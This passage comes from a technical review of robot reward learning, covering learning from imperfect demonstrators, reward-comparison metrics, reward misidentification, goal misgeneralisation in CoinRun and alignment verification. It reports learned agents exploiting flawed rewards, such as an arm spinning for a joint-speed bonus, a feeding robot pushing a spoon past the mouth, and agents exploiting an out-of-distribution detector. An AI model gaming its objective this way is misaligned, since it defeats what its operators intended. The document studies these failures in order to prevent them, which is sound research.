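The simulated tests avoided this problem. In a grid world, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew each demonstrator's biases independently from a distribution with a mean of zero, and IRLEED's policies did 30% better on average than standard maximum-entropy learning. In Lunar Lander, with demonstrators who were both biased and unreliable, IRLEED earned 134% of the best demonstrator's return, while a similar method that ignored differences in skill earned 81%. The only human data came from skilled players of two Atari games, whose recordings differed from the simulator in colour and timing. When the researchers added these recordings to simulated demonstrations, IRLEED scored 17% higher than the method that ignored skill. This shows that IRLEED can cope with mismatched data, but it is little evidence of how it would handle novices. Outside the grid world, Beliaev and Pedarsani did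 not check whether the learned rewards were right, and they give no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than standard methods.

### Combining feasible reward sets

Kim and colleagues avoid modelling how people make mistakes. Each demonstrator k instead has a declared level εₖ, which is an upper limit on how far their return falls below the best possible one. The feasible reward set then becomes

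feasible set = all rewards r for which loss(r, k) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k

where loss(r, k) is the best possible return under r minus the return that demonstrator k would earn under r. As before, rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, which gives the levels a fixed scale. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set.

Suppose the operator wants only route B, so the true reward is 0 for route A and 1 for route B. Two people give demonstrations, and both declare their real losses.

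| Demonstrator | How often they take B | Declared level | Feasible rewards for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 0.2 | 0 to 0.625 |
| Second | 95% | 0.05 | 0 to 0.526 |
| Both together | | | 0 to 0.526 |

Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by how much the operator's ideal behaviour could lose under any reward still in the set. They prove that this is at most

‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε

where d\* records how often the ideal policy takes each action in each state, and d and ε are the same record and the declared level for any one demonstrator or any weighted average of them. The double bars mean adding up the absolute differences. The second person differs from the ideal by 0.05 on each route, so the bound is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15. The actual figure is 0.526 − 0.474, or about 0.05.

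A second theorem holds even if no demonstrator is close to ideal. Roughly, it requires that for every badly wrong reward, at least one demonstrator would have lost more under that reward than their declared level allows. People who are each good at a different part of a task might meet this condition.

A reward with a small error by this measure can still lead to large regret. A reward of 0.52 for route A and 0.48 for route B is in the feasible set, and ideal behaviour loses only 0.04 under it. But a robot that maximised this reward would always take route A, the worst outcome for the operator. If every declared level is above zero, the set always contains rewards like this, because any behaviour loses little under an almost constant reward. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the feasible reward that most separates the demonstrators' average return from that of a worse baseline, such as random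 behaviour. In the two-person example, this rule picks the true reward.

### Where likelihood and ranking methods keep an error

Kim and colleagues prove that their method's error bound can be arbitrarily small in cases where two rival approaches still have a large error. The first approach finds the reward that makes everyone's behaviour most probable, using a β for each person that is fixed in advance from their declared level. Suppose the second person from the table has a β of 5, and novices who always take route A each have a β of 0.5. If everyone makes the same number of trips, ten novices are enough to make the learned reward favour route A. With a feasible set, the novices would have a declared level of 1, which excludes no rewards, so adding more of them would not change the result. Estimating β from the data would not necessarily help the first approach, because a novice who always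 takes the wrong route looks more reliable than a careful person who occasionally slips.

The feasible set does not fully solve this example either, because the robot needs a baseline that is worse than the average demonstrator. Random behaviour is no longer worse, since the average demonstrator now takes route B less often than a random policy would. If the robot used random behaviour as its baseline anyway, the selection rule would give route A the highest feasible reward, 0.526, and the robot would take route A.

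The ranking example has three routes. One person always takes the best route, two people nearly always take the second best, and one takes the worst. A ranking learner is given only the information that each of the first three people did better than the fourth. The second-best route appears in more of the higher-ranked demonstrations, so the learner gives it all the reward. The feasible set gets this case right, but it also uses information the ranking learner lacks, since the first person's declared level of zero effectively marks that person as flawless.

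Kim and colleagues ran their experiments on a grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcuts. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, and in the other, each knew only one shortcut, different from the others'. The table shows how much the ideal policy loses under the learned reward, so lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
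|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows more than the last | Likelihood | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different shortcut | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different shortcut | Likelihood | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second test is more impressive because no demonstrator knew more than one of the 20 shortcuts. In another experiment, a small language model learned to score solutions to arithmetic problems from five simulated demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five tools correctly. After learning from all five, the model scored the correct solution above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The likelihood method averaged 32%, worse than chance.

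Kim and colleagues did not test the method on robots or with human demonstrators, and the declared levels could be hard to obtain. If the first person in the two-route example declared a level of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the feasible rewards for route A would run from 0.375 to 0.531. This range excludes the true reward and suggests that the operator has no strong preference. A level that is too high is safer but may not exclude any rewards. Setting the right level requires knowing how much a novice loses under a reward that nobody has written down. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with high levels and lowering them while checking performance, but the designer then needs another way to recognise good performance.

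### Robots that expect people to teach

A person who knows that a robot is learning may act differently to help it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats this as a game in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. The robot keeps a probability for each possible reward function and chooses the action with the best expected return. Because it remains uncertain, it can keep learning from what the person does. The person has a reason to choose actions that reveal the goal, since a robot that understands the goal is more useful.

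Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, worked out a version for people who choose imperfectly. The person picks an action a with probability proportional to

exp(β·Q(s, b, a, a_R; θ))

where s is the state, b is the robot's current belief, a_R is the robot's action, θ is the person's goal, and Q is the return the pair can then expect. Q depends on b because an action that corrects a mistaken belief improves what the robot does later. The robot uses the same formula to interpret the action and update its belief. This is circular, because the value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it. The method therefore looks for a choice rule and an interpretation that fit each other.

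In a simulated kitchen, a person wants soup but the robot believes they want salad. The person waits instead of adding spinach. An ordinary learner assumes that the person acts as though the robot already knew the goal, and it fails to work out that they want soup. The cooperative robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would probably have added the spinach, so it switches to soup. With four possible recipes, the pair made the right meal this often:

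| How reliably the person chooses | Ordinary learner | Cooperative learner |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These people were simulated, and under the cooperative method they reasoned exactly as the robot expected. A real cook might stop because the phone rang, and the robot would take the pause as a hint. The method also assumes that people can tell what the robot believes, perhaps from its behaviour, but many participants in the study by Merker and colleagues failed to do so. Fisac and colleagues also note that several conventions may work equally well. A person could press a blue button to ask for a blue object or, if both sides expect it, for a red one. People usually settle on the obvious convention, but nothing in the mathematics favours it.

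### Asking about neglected features

A robot can avoid some of this guesswork by telling the person what it is unsure about. Merker and colleagues designed Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ) for demonstrators who neglect some features. It relies on people's tendency to keep a feature within a narrow range when they are paying attention to it.

A narrow range for one feature may be wide for another, so the robot first simulates demonstrators who care about different combinations of features and records how much each feature varies. In an invented example, the distance from the laptop typically varies by 5 centimetres between trips when people attend to it and by 20 when they don't. If the distances are normally distributed, a variation of 10 centimetres across a person's ten demonstrations is about 80 times more probable when the person is ignoring the laptop than when they are attending to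 it. ASQ combines these calculations across all the features and picks the most probable set of neglected ones. Before this, a language model removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple, because these would also vary widely.

The robot then says which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. The answer helps in two ways. The person may demonstrate that feature more carefully, and the robot now has grounds for assuming where the person's attention was. It gives each feature a separate β for each batch of demonstrations:

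| Demonstrations | β for the neglected feature | β for the other features |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question | Low | High |
| After the question | High | Low |

From demonstrations alone, the robot can learn only the product of a feature's β and its weight. ASQ fixes the values of β by assumption, so the robot can estimate the weights. It learns about the laptop mainly from the second batch of demonstrations and about everything else mainly from the first. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, ASQ recovered better rewards than asking about random features, although the advantage varied when people neglected two features at once.

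### The 12-person study

In the study by Merker and colleagues, 12 participants taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The learned reward's score fell slightly when they taught without guidance (by 0.018) or after watching the arm move (by 0.016). It rose by 0.021 when the robot first gave an explanation that named the neglected feature. The difference between this condition and the other two is small but statistically clear.

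Most of the effect seems to come from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When the robot gave every feature the same β, demonstrations given after an explanation lowered the score by 0.017, about as much as those in the other conditions. When it used ASQ's weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Merker and colleagues argue that only an explanation justifies this weighting, because otherwise the robot doesn't know what the person was attending to. That is reasonable, but it means that the explanation mainly helped the robot interpret the demonstrations and did not clearly improve the demonstrations themselves.

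After an explanation, participants let the features the robot had not named vary more, which suggests that they were concentrating on the one it had named. But the named feature varied more too. Some participants took "uncertain about the laptop" as a request to stay as far away as possible, while others showed a safe working distance and ended up closer than before. On average, participants kept almost the same distance from the laptop as without guidance. A question can direct someone's attention to a feature without making clear what kind of answer the robot needs.

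The study setup also favoured ASQ. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study did not test what happens when the robot's diagnosis is wrong. Participants were not complete beginners, and they knew that all four objectives mattered, so none of them stood in for an operator who really doesn't care about the laptop. ASQ relies on the language model to remove such features in advance, but the model can estimate only what people typically care about. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether an uncertain feature matters. Five participants preferred explanations, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance.

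### Which errors remain

The methods correct different mistakes, so the best choice depends on what is wrong with the demonstrations and what else is available.

| Method | What it needs | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| T-REX | Someone who can rank the attempts | Faults the ranker misses, and trends that stop outside the range of the attempts |
| D-REX | A demonstrator who does better than chance | Consistent mistakes |
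| IRLEED | A record of who gave each demonstration | Biases that the demonstrators share |
| Feasible sets | A true limit on each person's losses | A wrong choice among the rewards that remain |
| Cooperative learning | A person who acts in order to inform the robot | Accidents that the robot takes as hints |
| ASQ | A list of relevant features and a person who can demonstrate them on request | Consistent mistakes, which look like careful attention |

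Mistakes that everyone makes in the same way are the hardest to correct. Suppose a joystick tilts the cup by about the same amount whenever anyone moves the arm sideways. IRLEED then has no differences between people to remove. ASQ finds little variation in the tilt, so it assumes that people were controlling it and doesn't ask about it. A feasible set can include the true reward if the declared levels allow for the tilt, but it will also include rewards that treat the tilt as harmless. Even T-REX learns nothing about tilt if every attempt has the same amount of it.

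The robot could break this pattern by making some attempts itself, because it does not have to use the joystick. It could carry one cup level and another tilted, and ask the person which they prefer. The person would only need to recognise good behaviour. But the online workers who compared Atari videos made mistakes even with a majority vote, and their choices could be checked against the game's score, unlike preferences about how a robot should carry coffee.

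## Why a learned reward can pass its tests and still misdirect the robot

A reward learned from a real operator has no game score to check it against, so the designer usually measures its accuracy on held-out comparisons. The designer sets aside some of the trajectory pairs that the operator has compared, trains the reward on the rest, and counts how often, in the pairs set aside, the reward gives the higher return to the trajectory the operator preferred.

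In simulation, researchers choose the true reward themselves, which allows other checks. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed those that researchers on human-robot interaction use. Most either compare the weights or compare the resulting behaviour. One common measure of each kind is

weight alignment = θ̂·θ\* / (‖θ̂‖·‖θ\*‖)

relative reward = θ\*·Φ(ξ̂) / (highest value of θ\*·Φ(ξ) over all trajectories ξ)

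Weight alignment is 1 if the learned weights θ̂ point in the same direction as the true weights θ\*, whatever their scale. Relative reward is the share of the best possible true return that the robot earns.

The three measures can disagree. Here are two learned rewards for the coffee table, where the operator's weights are 4 for an upright cup, −1 for height, 2 for distance from the laptop and 3 for distance from the person:

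| Learned weights | Comparisons right | Weight alignment | Route taken | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, −1, 2, 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.93 | Person's side | 0.83 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.55 | Far side | 1 |

The second reward gives no weight to the cup, the height or the laptop, but the robot still takes the operator's favourite route. On another table, the robot might tip the coffee out to get a few centimetres farther from the person. Relative reward describes one robot in one setting, and weight alignment does not measure what the robot will do with the weights.

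### How far the measures can mislead

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that both weaknesses can be arbitrarily severe. Their first theorem shows that if weight alignment is even slightly below 1, there is no limit to how much true reward the robot can lose. Their second shows that a robot can earn nearly all the available reward in training and almost none in a test setting.

A tiny error in the weights can make a robot fail at its task entirely. In an invented example, an operator wants an arm to reach a target and doesn't care how fast its joints turn. The learned reward has the right weight for reaching, 1, but a weight of 0.01 for joint speed, so its alignment is 0.99995. Reaching the target earns 10 points. If the arm can instead spin until its joint speeds add up to 2,000, spinning earns 20 points under the learned reward, so the robot spins, which is worth nothing to the operator.

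The paper's example is milder. A robot drives to a goal along smooth curves, and the user cares equally about a short path and a comfortable ride. Two estimates of the user's weights err by the same amount in opposite directions.

| Weights (path length, comfort) | Weight alignment | Regret, first goal | Regret, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

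A designer can tell the two estimates apart by their regret, though not by their weight alignment. But one who tested only on the first goal would pick the estimate that does worse on the second.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew random weights for three tasks (navigation, driving and serving drinks) to see how common such cases are. The average correlation between weight alignment and relative reward was between 0.41 and 0.45. The correlation between relative reward in one setting and in another was 0.44 for navigation and 0.48 for driving, but 0.80 for serving drinks. These figures probably overstate the problem for a good learning algorithm, because the estimates were random guesses and most were far from the user's weights, but they do support testing in several settings.

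### Distances between reward functions

Comparing two rewards by their weights works only if both use the same features, and many learned rewards are neural networks with no explicit list of features. Comparing the networks' outputs directly doesn't work either, because potential shaping can change every output without changing the best behaviour.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance, called EPIC, that ignores such differences. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), which uses EPIC as part of a training objective, gives its two steps in full. The first converts each reward r to a standard form:

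C(r)(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + E[γ·r(s′,A,S′) − r(s,A,S′) − γ·r(S,A,S′)]

E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn independently of one another. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The first term in the average takes away γΦ(s′), the second restores Φ(s), and what remains averages to zero if S and S′ come from the same distribution. The second step measures the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and converts it to a distance:

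EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for exact opposites and about 0.71 for unrelated ones. A correlation also ignores scale, so doubling a reward would not change the distance. Adding a potential of 100 at the lid dispenser would not change it either. The EPIC paper proves that the distance limits the regret of the best policies for the learned reward. In its experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one also predicted the return of policies trained on the learned reward, even in new environments.

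The result depends on which states and actions the researcher samples. Because S and S′ are independent, many sampled steps, such as a cup jumping across the room, could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC therefore evaluates learned rewards outside the data they were trained on, where their values are inaccurate.

*STARC* (2023) generalises the approach to a family of distances. Each distance converts the rewards to a standard form that removes both potential shaping and S′-redistribution, rescales them to the same size, and measures how far apart they are. The 0-to-1 measure that Skalse and Abate use to analyse wrong human models belongs to this family. These distances are useful for studying learning algorithms, but they cannot certify a reward learned from a real operator because a designer needs the true reward to calculate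 them.

### Accurate rewards that fail

Held-out accuracy remains the practical check, but a reward can score well on it and still lead the robot to a bad choice. Suppose a robot can take 1,000 routes, and the learned reward orders 999 of them perfectly but puts the worst route at the top. Only 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs involve that route, so the reward gets 99.8% of comparisons right. Accuracy is an average over all pairs, but the robot takes the route with the highest reward, which here is the worst one. The test pairs also usually come from the same source as the training pairs, and a robot that searches for a high score may find behaviour that neither set contains.

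*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* is the first systematic study of this failure, which Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call reward misidentification. They tested three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In another task, a robot arm has to feed a person with a spoon, and in the third, it has to scratch an itch on a person's arm.

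For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and replaced a share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. This produced 324 trajectories of varying quality. Comparing every pair by true reward gave 52,326 error-free preferences. They trained a neural network on these preferences to learn a reward, then trained a policy on that reward for a million steps. The test set contained 1,770 comparisons between 60 other trajectories.

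| Task | Test accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward | Learned return of the policy trained on the learned reward | Learned return of the policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45 | 3 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 | 124 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 17 | 10 |

The last two columns show that the fault was in the learned reward. In all three tasks, it scored the failing policy higher than the successful one, so the robot was doing well by that reward. If training had only failed to find good behaviour, the reward would still have scored the successful policy higher.

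The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the person's mouth and sometimes on behind the head. Its reward had learned to reduce the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them:

| Position of the spoon | Distance from the mouth | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front | 20 | 20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | 20 | −20 |

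The two columns are identical in front of the face, and nearly all the training trajectories approached from there. The comparisons therefore did little to determine which of the two the network learned. Past the mouth, the signed difference keeps falling, so the learned reward keeps rising.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun instead of reaching the target. In the test comparisons, the learned reward had correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. But it also gave a slight bonus for joint speed, which happened to correlate with high reward in the training data. The arm could spin fast enough for that bonus to outweigh everything else in the learned reward.

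More data helped unevenly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% at feeding, but only from 0% to 1% at scratching. A simulated running robot was an exception, as its learned reward no longer favoured the worse policy once there was enough data. The robot's true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which the network could observe directly.

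### Distractors, noise and missing information

Tien and colleagues then tested what makes misidentification worse. One factor was distractors, inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds in Reacher. The arm performed better as the researchers removed more of them. Removing distractors did not help with feeding, because there the network misused a relevant input, the signed difference.

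Noise in the preferences made the resulting policies much worse, even though test accuracy stayed high. A simulated person with a β of 1 mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. Some rewards with 99.5% accuracy on validation data, another held-out set, led to worse behaviour than rewards with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from fewer comparisons.

EPIC gave conflicting verdicts on the noisy feeding reward, depending on where the researchers measured it:

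| Preferences used in training | EPIC distance from the true reward, on the training data | EPIC distance on behaviour seen during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Error-free | 0.165 | 0.130 |

The noisy reward looks better on the training data. A larger neural network showed the same reversal. It was closer to the true reward than a smaller network on the training data, but further away on the states its policy later visited.

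Missing information did the most damage in the feeding task. In a separate comparison, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the learned reward included information about the food and 4% when it did not. Without that information in the reward, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The policy itself did not need to observe the food, since one trained on the true reward without observing it succeeded 99% of the time.

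The network sometimes failed even when its inputs contained all the relevant information. Scratching depends on a combination of contact, movement and limited force, and the network never learned this combination from the raw measurements. Its performance improved sharply once the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had taken place.

Two remedies failed. The researchers used a second network to detect when the robot strayed from the training data and penalised it for doing so, but the robot learned to exploit that network's errors too. They also retrained the reward 50 times, each time after collecting new comparisons that included the robot's latest behaviour. The robot still performed poorly, even though the reward's test error stayed low. They describe this second experiment as preliminary.

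Conditions were mostly favourable, since the main experiment had plentiful data and no labelling errors. But Tien and colleagues chose these tasks because they show the problem, so the results cannot indicate how often it occurs. No people took part, and they would probably have introduced errors.

### Later attempts at a remedy

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks with misleading cues in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In some tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal, and the water ripples while the agent moves. Agents that walk straight to the goal stop there, so still water is correlated with success, and a learned reward may come to favour still water wherever the agent is.

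Their method has a person make the comparisons that should most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, and it sorts the attempts into one complete ranking. Placing a new attempt in the ranking therefore implies how it compares with all the others. In a task with lava, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7, mainly because fewer training runs settled on the wrong cue. The method had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but the statistical evidence is modest because each task had only five runs. Mistaken preferences could also do more harm with this method, since one wrong placement produces many wrong comparisons.

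A person can also say why they prefer an attempt. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested the use of such reasons with a simulated robot that should always handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube had the same colour throughout each task, so a reward could get every comparison right by colour alone. The researchers then swapped the colours for testing.

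Their method, ReCouPLe, represents a trajectory as a vector φ and the stated reason, such as "the cube is larger", as a vector ψ from a language model. It splits the trajectory vector in two:

part related to the reason = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²)·ψ

part unrelated to the reason = φ − (part related to the reason)

Training then pushes the first part to account for the preference and the second to be neutral. The larger cube is red in some tasks and blue in others, but the same reason applies in both, so colour cannot explain all the preferences.

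On a cube-pulling task learned from camera images, a standard reward scored 100% on ordinary test comparisons but 5% after the colour swap. Training on four tasks together raised the score after the swap to 59% without reasons and to 98% with ReCouPLe, which used reasons. ReCouPLe also produced more successful policies than the comparison methods. On a task of picking up the larger cube, with measured positions instead of images, ReCouPLe kept much of its advantage when only a quarter of the preferences came with reasons, scoring 78% after the swap against 54% for a standard reward.

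The researchers generated both the preferences and the reasons automatically, and in the cube tasks the reason was always correct. A real user explaining why they prefer one coffee route might mention the laptop but not the person sitting nearby, and the robot would then tend to learn that the person is irrelevant.

### When the reward is right but the policy is not

Correcting the reward does not guarantee the right behaviour if the robot uses it only during training, because the robot may have learned to pursue something that merely coincided with reward in the training environment. This failure, called goal misgeneralisation, leaves the robot competent in new surroundings but working towards the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes it from capability misgeneralisation, where the robot becomes incompetent.

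The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, agents often missed it and carried on to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, but "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" had led to the same behaviour in training.

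Success rates can also hide this fault. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent did not seek out the displaced coin and kept moving right past it. It still collected the coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, since the coin is often on the way.

A designer can tell the two faults apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the learned reward. Tien and colleagues' spinning arm scored high, so the reward was at fault. Running past the coin earns zero reward, so that fault was in the policy. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a system can also have both faults at once, with an imperfect objective that generalises badly. A robot that uses its reward to compare routes on every table, as the coffee robot does, avoids the policy fault.

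Varied training helps agents learn the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, examined how much variation is necessary. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and only 1% of training situations distinguish the true goal from a substitute, a policy that pursues the substitute loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may therefore leave the wrong goal in place. In two of their three simulated mazes, ordinary training failed unless about 10% of the situations distinguished the goals. In the third, the threshold was about 1%.

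The proposed remedy is to find the training situations in which the policy has the highest regret and practise those more often. An ideal version of this method provably avoids goal misgeneralisation. In most tests, practical versions still worked when situations in which the intended goal and a proxy call for different behaviour were much rarer than ordinary training could tolerate. But in one maze, a version that had to estimate regret from experience did worse than ordinary training. The method also assumes that the reward is reliable in these rare situations. A reward learned from people is likely to be least reliable there, so the method could train the robot more often on situations where the reward is wrong.

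Recent evidence suggests that the unintended goals are predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, 96 of them on two different objects in succession. They then had each agent choose between the objects in 276 new pairs. Training had not rewarded one choice over another, yet a single score for each object, used in the Boltzmann formula, predicted which object an agent chose more often in 90% of held-out pairs.

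Shape generally influenced the agents' preferences more than colour, and goals learned in the first stage of training persisted through the second. When the two training objects shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and the new feature less than they otherwise would have. If robots learn in the same way, one trained to fetch red mugs and then red plates might care more about red than about plates. The experiments used simple mazes, and a robot's training is far more varied. Still, they show that consistent behaviour in new situations is no evidence that a robot has the intended goal.

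### Checks that look beyond test accuracy

A better test can ask fewer questions if it asks the right ones. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) treats this as a design problem. A policy π is ε-value aligned if its true return falls short of the best possible by at most ε from every state s:

V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

The aim is to find a short test that separates aligned robots from misaligned ones within a chosen error rate. The test questions can be about the robot's rewards, its estimates of future return, its preferences between trajectories, or its actions.

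In the coffee example, asking which of the two detours the robot ranks higher can be enough to show whether it will take the operator's favourite route. This works if the robot's other three weights are right and its weight for the person is not negative, because it then takes that route whenever its weight for the person is above about 1.3. A long test that only compared routes with the path over the laptop would miss the fault, because even a robot that gives the person no weight gets those comparisons right.

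The provable version of the method assumes that the robot acts rationally on its reward, but a robot with a misgeneralised goal does not. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein write in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* that it also cannot verify behaviour in situations absent from training, and that it can detect a misaligned reward but not repair it.

Mahmud and colleagues have the robot explain its reward instead. In their example, a self-driving car has learned from drivers who stop for people walking dogs. The car could have learned a reward for stopping for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, since all of these fit the data. A tester picks a situation from the training data and asks which features affect the reward there. If the explanation shows that dogs have almost no weight of their own, the tester can see that the car may not stop for a stray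 dog, even though no stray dog appears in the data. The tester rejects the explanation and picks the better of two alternatives, and the robot updates its reward to match.

For rewards that are weighted sums, each such choice halves the remaining possibilities on average, so seven choices would eliminate more than 99% of them if the explanations vary at random and the tester never errs. In one of five simulated tests, coins and enemies had fixed colours in training and different colours afterwards. A standard method earned an average of 0, compared with 29.1 for the method with explanations and 29.3 for the best possible policy. In about 11% of cases in the dog example, the car still ran into the hazards it should have avoided.

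The form of an explanation affects what a tester can learn about the reward. One version showed how strongly each feature affected the reward but not in which direction, so a tester could see that dogs had an effect but not whether the car was rewarded for avoiding them.

Even an explanation that includes the direction would probably miss the feeding robot's error. When the spoon is in front of the face, the explanation would correctly show that moving towards the mouth increases the reward. The error appears only when the spoon is behind the head, where a proper reward would favour a different direction, and a tester who picks situations from the training data would seldom look there. Tien and colleagues found the error by examining the reward along the path the trained robot took. A designer can do the same by letting the robot maximise its reward in simulation and showing the operator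 the result before the real robot is used. Most people would recognise that a spoon behind the head is wrong, but they could more easily miss a route that passes slightly too close to someone's elbow.

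## General-purpose reward models for robots, tested against human judgement

A robot may make thousands of attempts in training, too many for an operator to watch. Embodied reward models score these attempts automatically. Each model takes a video of a robot and a written instruction, and returns a score for how well the robot is doing. One model can score many tasks, so the operator doesn't have to give demonstrations or comparisons for each new task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods of this general kind.

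Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, write such a model as

R(o₁, …, o_T; c) → r₁, …, r_T

where o_t is what the cameras show at time t, c is the instruction and r_t is the score at that moment. A robot can learn a policy that maximises the scores, or it can consider several possible actions while it works and take the one with the highest score.

### How the models produce a score

ReWiND learns from videos of successful demonstrations by treating time as progress. In a video with T frames, frame t should score t/T, so the halfway frame should score 0.5. On its own, this would teach the model that every video shows a success. The training therefore adds synthetic failures, such as successful videos played backwards. In the version that Tian and colleagues tested, training minimises

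loss = Σ [(r_t − t/T)² + (r_t⁻)²]

where r_t⁻ is the score for a frame of a synthetic failure, which should be 0.

Generative Value Learning (GVL) involves no training. It shuffles the video frames, sends them to a general-purpose vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images), and asks what percentage of the task is complete in each frame. Without the shuffling, the model could produce plausible answers by raising the percentage a little each time.

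Robo-Dopamine fine-tunes a vision-language model to compare two moments in a task. Given images of the start and the goal, the model returns a number between −1 and 1 for the change from the earlier moment to the later one. A positive number is the share of the remaining distance that was covered, and a negative number is the share of the progress so far that was lost. If a task is 60% complete, a change of +0.5 takes it to 80%, and a change of −0.5 after that takes it to 40%.

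RoboReward, another fine-tuned model, grades a whole attempt from 1 to 5. Its training data include shortened videos of successful attempts, videos paired with the wrong instruction, and some real failures. Robometer learns from both progress labels and comparisons between attempts. It outputs the progress at each frame, the probability that the robot has succeeded, and the probability that one attempt is better than another.

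### Why progress differs from what the operator wants

The three coffee routes all take ten steps and end with the cup at the far end of the table. A model that had learned ReWiND's targets perfectly would score the steps of each route 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, for a total of 5.5. The operator values the routes at 53, 60 and 72. The targets don't depend on how near the cup passes to the laptop or the person. The operator could add "keep away from the laptop" to the instruction, but successful demonstrations contain no examples of a robot losing points for ignoring such a request.

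Progress is also harder to judge than success. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that the same image can represent different amounts of progress, depending on the task and on what the robot has already done or undone. A gripper holding a cup above a table could be halfway through putting the cup down or have just picked it up by mistake.

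Value-order correlation, a common test of these models, has the same weakness as the training targets. It measures whether a model's scores rise from frame to frame in videos of successful demonstrations, so a model that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect result. As Liang and colleagues note, a good result doesn't establish that the score responds when progress stalls or goes backwards.

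### Agreement with human ratings

Tian and colleagues compared three models with human judgements from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites test general-purpose robot policies. An evaluator writes an instruction, and the same robot attempts it under several policies whose identities are hidden. The evaluator rates each attempt from 0 to 100 and explains in writing why one of two attempts was better. The comparison covered 723 tasks with two to six attempts each.

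The researchers took every pair of attempts at a task that the evaluator had rated differently and checked whether a model ranked them in the same order as the evaluator. They summed the model's scores over time to get its overall score for each attempt. Guessing would get half of the pairs right.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Pairs in the right order (range across the three models) |
|---|---|---|
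| Picking up and placing objects | 427 | 72–77% |
| Turning objects to a new position | 68 | Low to mid 60s |
| Pouring | 30 | Low to mid 60s |
| Using tools | 47 | 52–62% |

Even on the easiest tasks, the models got about one pair in four wrong, and on tasks involving tools they did little better than guessing. Some of the disagreement may come from the test rather than the models. A single evaluator rated each set of attempts, and Tian and colleagues do not report how often a second person would have agreed. Close pairs also count as much as obvious ones. But this wouldn't explain why accuracy falls on more delicate tasks, unless people also disagree more about those tasks.

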